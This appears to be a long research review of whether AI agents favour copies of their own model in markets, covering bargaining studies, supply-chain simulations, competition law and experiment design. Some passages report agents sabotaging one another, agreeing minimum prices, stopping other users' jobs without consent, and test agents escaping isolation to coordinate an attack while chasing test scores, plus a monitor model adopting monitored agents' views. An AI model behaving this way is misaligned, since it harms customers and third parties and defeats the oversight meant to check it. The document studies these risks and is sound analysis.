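| Suppliers on one model spare each other | Some models name high prices when told that the other seller decides as they do | Suppliers recognise copies in a long market and compete less as a result |
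| Agents discount warnings from other models | Models follow a wrong majority from their own family more often than one from another family | They also discount warnings about supplies, and their orders get worse |
| Firms on a minority model lose partners | Early losses can compound in a simulated market | Buyers drop suppliers because of their model, and enough buyers share the bias |

### A buyer that favours its own model

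The closest evidence comes from *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents on eleven models from seven companies could delegate parts of a task to the other models. Several agents chose models from their own company 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. For example, if a company had three of the eleven models, an agent on one of them would pick one of the other two 20% of the time by chance. The chosen models were related to the agent but weren't copies of it. The offers also weren't equal, so an agent may have had good reasons for its choice.

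A supplier's agent may also have to impress the buyer in conversation. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well agents handled customer complaints, and each judge showed its largest preference for agents from its own family. The preference was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much weaker in GPT-5. This bias may be weaker when models judge written bids. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models' preference for their own CVs was generally weaker against other models' CVs than against human-written ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred their own CVs to other models', but the effect was no longer significant after controlling for human judgements of quality.

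Agents can choose a worse item because of the source it is labelled with. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied how 12 models searching for items such as products and hotels chose between items from different websites or services. When one item met one requirement fewer than the other, agents still chose it about two-thirds of the time if it came from a source they preferred and the better item came from one they avoided. When the sources were swapped, they almost never chose the worse item. Relabelling an item with a preferred source made agents choose it more often. But the models largely agreed on which sources they preferred, so they were responding to something like a shared reputation rather than kinship.

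No one seems to have tested whether a buying agent favours a supplier that runs on its own model when the bids are otherwise equal. Suppose that a buyer holds 1,000 tenders, each with two equal bids, and picks the supplier on its own model in 65.6% of them. That supplier would win 656 tenders and its rival 344. The 65.6% figure is borrowed from Lehr and colleagues, who calculated it from ratings, not choices.

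The *log-odds* of winning are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose that each 1% the favoured supplier adds to its price lowers its log-odds by 0.2. Its advantage is then gone at a price premium of

ln(0.656 / 0.344) / 0.2 = 0.645 / 0.2 ≈ 3.2%

| Favoured supplier's price premium | Tenders it wins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 656 |
| 1% | 610 |
| 2% | 561 |
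| 3.2% | about 500 |

If each order is worth $10,000, a supplier with a 3.2% premium collects an extra $320 on each of 500 orders. The buyer overpays by $160,000, or 1.6% of its total spending.

The result depends mostly on the invented figure for price sensitivity. If flour from two mills were so similar that each 1% difference in price shifted the log-odds by 1 instead of 0.2, the premium would be only about 0.65%. The bias would still decide many tenders with equal prices.

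### Bargaining between copies

A buyer could also bargain harder or less hard with a copy. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The two took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earned anything without a deal. In most of the experiments, Liang and Xu also told the agents in the prompt that each round of delay would reduce the value of their profit.

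In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. They captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, which is the combined profit from trading the best quantity. When demand is high, that surplus is about $2,160.

The agents were slow, however, and took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a benchmark of 1.25 for perfectly rational players. In theory, such players settle in the first round if the buyer makes the first offer. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. After the penalty for delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

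All these figures come from models bargaining with copies of themselves. Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from three different companies, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. All of these negotiations ended in agreement, as did all those between copies of the same model. Mixed pairs captured 96.8% of the surplus on average, while pairs of copies captured 98.9%, and both took about 3.3 rounds. Most of the mixed pairs' shortfall arose when Qwen sold to another model.

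The pairs differed much more in how they divided the surplus. The table shows the buyer's share.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen gets the largest share from every seller when it buys, and GPT gets the smallest, so the differences between buyers mostly reflect how each model bargains with anyone. Read alone, the bottom row would suggest that Qwen sellers favour their copies, since they leave a Qwen buyer far more than they leave a GPT buyer. The top row alone would suggest that GPT sellers disfavour theirs.

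As a rough check, one can assume that each model is equally tough with every partner, though perhaps tougher in one role than the other. Based on the results of the six mixed pairs, the buyer's share should then be 41% for two GPT agents, 56% for two Gemini agents and 84% for two Qwen agents. The actual shares were 38%, 54% and 91%. Only the 7-point gap for Qwen is sizeable, and it is much smaller than the 25-point difference between the shares that Qwen sellers leave to Qwen buyers and to GPT buyers.

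The prompts that Liang and Xu print also identify the other side only as "a buyer" or "a seller", so an agent could at most have guessed its partner's model from the partner's messages and offers. The study shows that one model's sellers can give their copies much better terms without being told that they are copies, but it can't show whether agents treat a known copy differently.

### Side deals and swings in orders

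Suppliers running on the same model could help each other by keeping prices high, but sellers in the long pricing simulations were never told whether their rivals were copies. Firms in a supply chain could also make side deals. Sara Amar's *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a chain made up of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, and records any proposals for such deals. In each of a game's 12 periods, every company places an order and can post a short public message. The rules allow companies to share information but forbid side payments and agreements that hurt customers.

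Amar tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in six games each. In each game, copies of one model ran all four companies in the supply chain. In half the games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock in period 5 and stopped its production for three periods.

Amar's keyword search found no proposals for side payments, though between 170 and 207 of each model's 288 messages appeared to share information such as orders, stock or forecasts. The lack of detected proposals is only weak evidence that copies don't collude, because the agents were told in their prompt that the game recorded violations, they had no means of paying each other, and the search might have missed a subtle proposal.

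The supply chain was unstable even though its agents shared a model and a message board. All three models produced a *bullwhip effect*, in which small changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times. One cause was that agents often ordered nothing for a while and then bought a large batch, although placing an order had no fixed cost. A typical retailer on GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units.

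A textbook ordering rule also produced large swings, and Amar found that a single model's results could vary greatly between runs. With the same customer demand and the same fire, the factory's ratio for GPT-6 Luna was 6.9 in one run and 113.4 in the next. Three games per condition are far too few to compare how models respond to a fire, let alone to detect a modest effect of identity.

Amar plans to let agents transfer money and to add a control condition without the message board. This should help to separate useful information sharing from harmful side deals. If the board mainly carries useful information, removing it should make the swings larger. If companies use it to arrange payments that harm customers, customers should be worse off when both the board and payments are available. Since prices in the game are fixed, the harm would probably appear as unfilled orders. The clearest design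 would test all four combinations of board and payments, because changing both at once would not show which one caused the effect. Amar would also need chains with more than one model, and labels that could be true or false, to detect identity discrimination.

### Warnings from another model

Agents could also distort orders by undervaluing information from other models. Suppose a grain merchant's agent warns of a poor harvest, and a mill's agent gives the warning less weight because it comes from a different model. Soffer and colleagues found a similar bias when models decide whose answers to accept, but no one seems to have tested whether it affects how they treat warnings about supplies.

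Even if it does, the orders wouldn't necessarily get worse. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) simulated a supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory. On day 11, a warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the importer's port for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

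Customers bought 4 units a day on average, so a three-day closure would hold up about 12 units. With a 50% chance of closure, the expected shortage was 6 units, and a simple rule would add that many to the importer's target stock. The AI agents reacted far more strongly, ordering up to about four times as many extra units as a benchmark chain that followed this rule. Most also stocked up at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port didn't supply directly.

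On average, the warning raised costs for chains run by all four models tested, significantly for two of them, while the best benchmark rule saved money. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't measurably reduce any AI chain's costs. An agent that discounted such a warning might do better, because its bias would offset its tendency to overreact. But these warnings came from an authority, and Joo and colleagues did not test how agents treat warnings from each other.

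Routine information about stock may be different. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue in which people played the beer game, on which the typhoon simulation is based. Sharing this information reduced the swings in their orders but didn't eliminate them. If agents ignored it whenever it came from a different model, a mixed chain might have larger swings than a chain of copies, but no one seems to have run that comparison either.

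### Firms on a minority model

A firm could lose trading partners if most other firms used a different AI model and their agents favoured copies of themselves. The minority earned less in the earlier population model, but that model assumed that agents always recognised their copies and favoured them completely. To test this, a supply chain experiment would need to compare markets in which different shares of firms use each AI model.

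In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), twenty retailers, each running on a different model, bid for limited stock, then set prices and wrote advertising slogans. The study did not include a market where all the retailers ran on the same model, so it can't show whether mixing models helps or harms anyone.

It also left little room for identity discrimination. The supplier sold to the highest bidders. The simulated shoppers noticed some retailers because of their slogans and bought from the cheapest of those that had the item in stock. None of them could reject a firm because of its model. Qwen3 30B-A3B earned nothing because it never made a valid bid.

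The results suggest how an early disadvantage could grow. Firms that won stock at the start had money for later bids, while those that didn't win any had little to sell and fell further behind. Over six steps, the four largest firms' combined share rose from 23% to 33%, and only about 40% of the firms remained active. If a firm lost its first few orders because of favouritism, the loss might compound in the same way, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

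Buyers might also choose partners by model without favouring their own. A buyer that knew the results of Liang and Xu would seek out sellers on Qwen3-Max because they give away so much of the surplus. Firms whose models bargain too hard might lose customers even if they had the most common model. An experiment on lost partners would have to separate this search for better terms from favouritism, for example by fixing the terms each seller offers.

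### Copies that share a resource

Agents for different users may also have to share something, such as a mill's delivery slots. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all the users, called a *coordinator*, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In its four settings, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking.

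The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate agents could message each other. The computing and code figures are the share of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The order and booking figures are the share of runs in which the agents respected one user's special request.

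| Setting | One agent for everyone | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Orders and bookings | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

Each team ran on a single model, so its members were copies of each other with different users and goals. Sharing a model was therefore not enough to make them coordinate well. When copies shared a computing budget, those running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

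The results can't show whether copies work together better or worse than agents on different models, because none of the teams was mixed. The coordinator ran on the same model as the team it was compared with, so the gap must come from dividing the work among agents with separate users and information, not from a difference between models. The system prompt printed for one of the agents in the computing task doesn't name that agent's model or any other agent's, so the agents may not have known they were copies.

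Some of the causes were ordinary. As teams in the computing task grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the order and booking tasks, the special request was almost always sent to the agent that completed the purchase, but in a third to a half of the runs it hadn't yet reached that agent's context. An observer might mistake this for indifference to another user's agent.

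Better instructions removed the gap in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending a call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Their coordinators, which did not have these instructions, succeeded much less often.

Copies can also overcrowd a shared resource because they reason alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose a road after reading a routing tip. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip made most of them crowd onto one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other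 model families shifted in the same direction but didn't all settle on one road.

In a group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The people did better because they reasoned differently from the majority and so had the emptier road. Widespread use of one model can therefore harm that model's users, even if no agent recognises or favours its copies.

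A small difference between copies can prevent this. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents on the same model could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Putting a different number in each agent's prompt raised the average from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 for groups on OpenAI's Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 for groups on Gemini. Giving all nine Sol agents the same number reduced their average to 5.12, so the improvement came from the differences between the prompts. The method failed with Claude Haiku, whose agents all requested the same option whatever number they saw.

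## Observations of deployed systems, and the reach of competition law

No published study appears to have documented identity discrimination between deployed agents. Researchers have followed agents on a social network, investigated an incident involving about 1,200 of them, and measured profit margins where firms use pricing software. None of this work was designed to compare how an agent treats its copies with how it treats agents on other models. Del Giudice and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no earlier research had investigated how agents act on the identity labels they receive.

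Discrimination would be hard to find, partly because most of the evidence would be in private records. The bakery's order history would show which mill won each order, but an investigator would also need to know what each mill had offered, which model ran its agent, and what the buying agent had read about those models.

Outsiders also can't tell from developers' own documents whether training encourages favouritism towards other agents, discourages it or ignores it. Soffer and colleagues point out that developers explain at length how their models should treat users, but say far less about other AI agents. The published guidance on other agents covers whose instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight it should give to another agent's answer.

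### Agents on a social network

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents do the posting, commenting and voting. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an agent to a model its owner selects. They can choose whom to answer, so Moltbook seems a natural place to look for favouritism.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed an archive of 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 Moltbook agents over about three weeks. The archive doesn't record which model each agent runs on, so it can't show whether Claude agents, for example, answer each other more often than they answer GPT agents. Adding the models' names might not be enough, because 93.5% of the agents belonged to a low-activity group, so most pairs would have too few exchanges to compare.

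For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, so they knew which model each agent ran on. Four of the agents had the same settings and instructions but ran on different models. The agent on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an average of 216 words per post or comment, and the one on GPT-5.4 wrote 96. The agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed in the general community, while the agent on Opus took part in five communities and the one on Qwen 3.6 Plus in six.

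Wilson and colleagues measured what each agent wrote and where, but not how it treated agents on other models. With only one agent per model, some of the differences between models may be due to chance. But if they are typical, they could mislead anyone who only counts replies. Agents on Sonnet would often reply to each other just because they were all in the general community, and this would look like favouritism even if none of them knew or cared which model the others ran on.

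There is also some indirect evidence against strong favouritism on Moltbook. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found no sign of agents adapting to their partners. However, an agent could write the same way to everyone and still be selective about whom it answers.

### Copies that fight and copies that help

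Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments, one of which was a response to behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three agents on the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. On every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

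How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Sharing a model doesn't stop agents from fighting when their instructions conflict. But the experiment included no agents from other developers, so it can't show whether Claude agents would have treated them better or worse than they treated each other.

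Anthropic also found that copies often made the same choice without needing to recognise each other. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and lost points. Hofstadter had hoped that players who reason alike would all cooperate instead. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all run on Claude.

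The most striking case of similar agents helping each other occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The agents divided up work, followed assignments from other agents, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

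About 95% of these agents ran on one unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the help passed between copies. This doesn't show that the agents preferred copies, because an agent on the research model that picked partners at random would have picked its own model about 95% of the time.

The agents did pay attention to whether others had the same task. Some formed teams with agents that did, which they called "exact duplicates". The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had been given its task, and the notes would have been just as useful to an agent on any other model. Agents also helped others with different tasks.

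Their motives are hard to determine. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how their tests were scored, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. (An agent could have several motives.) Some of those that made sacrifices thought they had already failed their own tasks. If they were right, they lost little by helping.

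Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that the public evidence makes it hard to separate concern for the group from self-interest. An agent might have valued the group's success in itself, or expected similar agents to serve its aims. Being near-duplicates might also only have made coordination easier, since an agent can guess where its copy will look for a message. These explanations predict different behaviour when the copies' interests conflict. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping, while one that helped because of shared goals should stop.

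Another explanation is the agents' training. Anderson says in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes the agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them as subagents, which carry out work assigned by a coordinating agent. An agent trained this way might follow any agent that assigned it work, whatever model that agent ran on.

The agents also had little reliable information about each other's identity, since anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published signing keys. These signatures show that two messages came from the same sender, but not which model the sender runs on.

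Favouritism could have affected the investigation too. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, some of them from agents running the same model. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Sol may read any transcript this way, so the finding isn't evidence of a bias towards copies. Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

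### How often copies meet

The effect of any bias between copies depends on how often they deal with each other, and good figures for deployed agents are scarce. Lin and colleagues searched the self-introductions of 10,465 Moltbook agents for the names of models. They could link about 1,290 to a model family, and 1,014 of those, or 79%, to Claude. Gemini came second with 82, and GPT had 35. Two agents drawn at random from those 1,290 would belong to the same family about 63% of the time.

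These figures are a weak guide even to Moltbook. Another 2,359 agents mentioned only OpenClaw, which can run on many models, and 6,696 gave no indication of their model. Depending on what those agents run on, Claude's share of the whole sample could be anywhere from about 10% to 97%. The sample covers only 6% of registered agents. A keyword search can also mistake a passing mention of Claude for a self-description, and an agent can be wrong about its own model. The Claude agents also ran on several versions, so many weren't copies of each other.

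The second mill needs to know what share of flour buyers use Qwen. That could be very different from Qwen's share of Moltbook or of AI use as a whole, so a better figure for Moltbook wouldn't help the mill much.

Financial regulators have worried about similar models for a different reason. In a December 2025 report on AI, the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, listed model uniformity among the features of AI that could make a crisis worse. If many institutions rely on similar models, they may take on similar risks and react to a shock in the same way, even if the models do not recognise one another.

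### Pricing software at petrol stations

The best-known field evidence on pricing software comes from petrol stations in Germany. In areas with two competing stations, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. Lee cites this as part of the evidence that such software raises prices in practice.

The ability of both programs to react quickly is a simpler explanation for their pricing than the idea that they recognised each other. If each station's software soon matches the other's price cuts, both programs can learn from prices alone that cutting is unprofitable. If only one station has the software, its rival may respond too slowly or irregularly for the software to learn this.

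The study by Assad and colleagues doesn't show an effect of sharing a program. They had no direct record of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. They compared pairs in which both stations had apparently adopted software with pairs in which only one had. To isolate the effect of a shared program, they would have needed to compare rivals using the same product with rivals using different products. The software also predates today's language models and would have had no beliefs about which program it was.

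Other field research suggests that prices can rise even when sellers don't use similar software. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices go up for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. Musolff (2022) found price patterns on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. Neither result depends on one program recognising another.

### When copies charge the same price

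Cartel law generally applies to firms that coordinate their prices, and equal prices alone don't prove coordination. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law also covers a *concerted practice*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. Both US and EU law allow a firm to watch its rivals and respond independently. Lee notes that this raises the questions of whether existing law can apply to collusion by autonomous agents and who should be liable if no human intended it.

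Suppose the two mills independently choose the same GPT model, and both their agents hold the price of flour at 84 cents when strong competition would bring it down to 75. Because this collusion is tacit, the mills have probably not broken cartel law.

The legal outcome is less clear if the agents held their prices because they recognised each other as copies. An agent that expects its copy to keep its price high is still only predicting what a rival will do, as a human manager might. But if a mill chose the model because its rival used it, and because it knew that copies avoid undercutting each other, that choice would be closer to a concerted practice. If the two owners had discussed the choice and settled on the same model, they would have an ordinary agreement, carried out through software.

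Messages between agents could also count as evidence. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents competed on price. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. If agents working for real firms did the same, a prosecutor would have a written agreement in the first case but only matching prices in the second, although customers might be no better off in the second case than in the first.

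The firms could hardly defend themselves by blaming the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under a firm's direction, so the firm is responsible for what the algorithm does. This principle determines who is liable for an infringement, but it doesn't make independent price matching an infringement.

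### A common supplier

Competitors can form a cartel without speaking to each other if they coordinate through a supplier. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, with the supplier as the hub and its dealings with each competitor as the spokes. US courts generally also look for a rim, which is an understanding among the competitors.

In the *Eturas* case in 2016, the EU's Court of Justice considered an online booking system that had sent its travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts. The court held that a national court could presume that an agency that knew about the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless the agency had distanced itself, for example by objecting. By the same reasoning, a mill might be at risk if its AI supplier announced that the supplier's selling agents never undercut each other and the mill kept using them without objecting.

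The best-known American case centres on shared data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential information from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and would let it train its models on such data only once the data was at least a year old.

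Using the same software supplier as a competitor may not be enough to breach competition law. In August 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. The plaintiffs did not argue on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the software, and it did not pass one hotel's confidential information to another.

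Two mills that rent the same general-purpose model are in a similar position to those hotels. They share a supplier, but the model doesn't normally give one mill's agent the other mill's private costs or planned prices. They would be more like RealPage's customers if a company built a pricing agent for mills and fed it confidential data from all of them.

California's law on shared pricing tools, AB 325, took effect in January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Since the definition isn't limited to confidential data, it might include a language model that reads public price lists for both mills. The law prohibits using or distributing such a tool only when this is part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting a price that the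 tool recommends.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. If the mills' agents matched prices without agreement or coercion, the mills would probably still win, but they might first face a longer and more expensive lawsuit in which the other side could ask to see their agents' instructions and records.

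American authorities have also argued for a broad reading of existing law. In March 2025 the Department of Justice filed a statement in a case about MultiPlan, a company that recommends how much health insurers should pay for certain treatments. The department argued that competitors who jointly rely on a shared algorithm can break the law even if they sometimes depart from its recommendations. On that reading, occasionally overriding its agent's price would not be enough to protect a mill. Whoever brought the case would still have to show that the mills had relied on the algorithm jointly, rather than simply bought the same product.

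### Providers that favour their own services

When a company favours its own services, the relevant rules are those against abusing a dominant position, which apply only if the company has enough market power. Alibaba, for example, develops Qwen and also runs online marketplaces. Suppose it offered the bakery a buying assistant that ranked mills higher if they used Alibaba's selling agents, even when other mills' offers were equally good. Cartel law wouldn't be the main concern, because this favouritism requires no agreement between competitors.

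In the leading European case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price-comparison service more prominently in search results than rival services. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The EU's Digital Markets Act now forbids large platforms designated as gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. It doesn't require proof of dominance in each case, but it covers only services the Commission has designated.

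A preference for copies differs from the Google case because it mainly benefits someone other than the developer. If the bakery's Qwen agent favours the first mill, an independent business gets the order. Alibaba gains only indirectly, when other mills switch to Qwen to win orders. This could happen without anyone at Alibaba intending it, and an authority would have to show that the company was dominant and that the bias harmed competition. A model's preference for its own developer, like the bias towards Anthropic that Betley and colleagues measured in Claude models, would resemble the Google case more closely.

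Much discrimination between agents would probably fall outside both sets of rules. A bakery can normally buy flour from whichever mill it likes, for any reason, so a mill it passes over would have no obvious claim against it. If its buying agent's bias made it overpay, the bakery might have a complaint against the company that supplied the agent, but it would first have to notice the bias.

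## What evidence would detect discrimination between agents

Suppose two mills' selling agents run on the same GPT model and both quote 84 cents for flour week after week. The agents might reason alike and reach the same figure separately, they might recognise each other as copies and avoid undercutting each other, or the mills might pay the same price for grain. Any of these would produce matching quotes, so the quotes alone can't show which explanation is right, a difficulty economists call an *identification problem*.

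The same problem arises when the bakery's Qwen agent keeps choosing a mill that also uses Qwen. The mill's flour might simply be better.

To tell two explanations apart, a researcher has to change something that matters under only one of them.

| Explanations to separate | What to change | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition or similar reasoning | Hide or swap the labels, but keep both models | Quotes change if the agents were responding to labels, and stay the same if they only reason alike |
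| Similar reasoning or shared conditions | Replace one mill's model, but keep its costs, instructions and information | Quotes move apart if the shared model mattered, and still match if shared conditions were enough |
| Recognition or shared conditions | Raise one mill's grain costs, but keep the labels | Quotes move apart if equal costs explained the match, and may stay together if the agents are protecting each other |

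These tests are imperfect because agents might recognise each other's writing even without labels, and a replacement model might behave much like the old one. More than one explanation can also be true at once, in which case each test measures how much one cause contributes.

### A full experiment

Earlier studies each varied part of what matters. Lehr and colleagues changed what a model read about its own identity. Del Giudice and colleagues changed all the labels in a group together, including the agent's own. Long and Teplica changed the partner's name, but their prompts also differed in other ways. A fuller experiment would vary the partner's true model, the partner's label and the agent's information about itself independently. It could use a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which an agent on Qwen makes the decision:

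1. Qwen and GPT each write several hundred short messages proposing that both players cooperate. People who don't know which model wrote a message discard any that promise more or argue at greater length than the rest.
2. The deciding agent reads one message. The sender's label is "Qwen", "GPT", "Teal" or missing, whichever model wrote the message.
3. The agent's own prompt states that it runs on Qwen, states that it runs on GPT, or doesn't mention its model.
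4. Two authors, four labels and three versions of the agent's prompt make 24 conditions. The researcher assigns each run to one of them at random.
5. The payoffs and the other instructions stay the same throughout, and the players have no earlier history. Half of the prompts in each condition list "cooperate" first and half list "defect" first.
6. In separate runs, the researcher asks the agent which model it runs on and which model sent the message. Asking during the game could draw attention to the labels.
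7. The researcher repeats the experiment with GPT as the deciding agent.

The messages are necessary because the partner's true model can affect the agent's choice only if the agent sees something the partner produced. The next table lists some possible results.

| The agent cooperates more when... | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| the label matches the model its own prompt names, even if the prompt is wrong | It favours what it takes to be its own model |
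| the label is "GPT", whatever its own prompt states | GPT has a good reputation |
| there is any label at all, including "Teal" | A named partner seems more cooperative than an anonymous one |
| its own model wrote an unlabelled message, whichever model is deciding | It recognises or prefers its own style |
| Qwen wrote the message, whichever model is deciding | Qwen writes more persuasive messages |

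The experiment should include several other models' names, because a single comparison could reflect an unrelated preference. In Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues' *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), GPT and Gemini favoured American brands and destinations. A GPT agent that prefers "GPT" to "Qwen" might therefore be favouring an American product, but this couldn't explain a preference for "GPT" over "Claude", which is also American. An extra condition could assign the agent a colour and test whether it favours partners with the same colour.

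The researcher could then repeat the test with purchases, using two bids with the same price, quality and delivery date. The order of the bids matters. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which AI shopping agents picked products from the top half of the list 77% of the time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) controlled for order by showing each pair of products in four arrangements, so that both products appeared first and carried the sales message equally often.

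If the researcher balances the order of the bids, an agent that always takes the first one will choose each label exactly half the time, which looks like impartiality. The researcher should therefore also report results for each position separately, and check that the agent switches to the other bid when it is clearly better.

### How many games it takes

Suppose that agents cooperate 50% of the time with a partner labelled as a different model, and the researcher wants to find out whether a copy's label raises this to 55%. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if the label has no effect, and requires an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference if it is real. The number of independent decisions needed under each label is then

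n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

or about 1,600 with a small margin. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% in the standard. The middle term reflects how much yes-or-no choices vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many decisions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this calculation.

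Rounds of the same game are not independent decisions, because a player that cooperates in round 3 will probably do so in round 4. Researchers correct for this with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If a game has m rounds and the correlation between rounds is ρ, then

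design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 rounds and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The researcher therefore needs 10.5 times as many decisions in each condition, or 16,800 instead of 1,600. At 20 decisions per game, that is 840 games.

| Correlation between rounds | Independent decisions that one 20-round game is worth | Games needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
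| 0.1 | 6.9 | 232 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 840 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1,448 |

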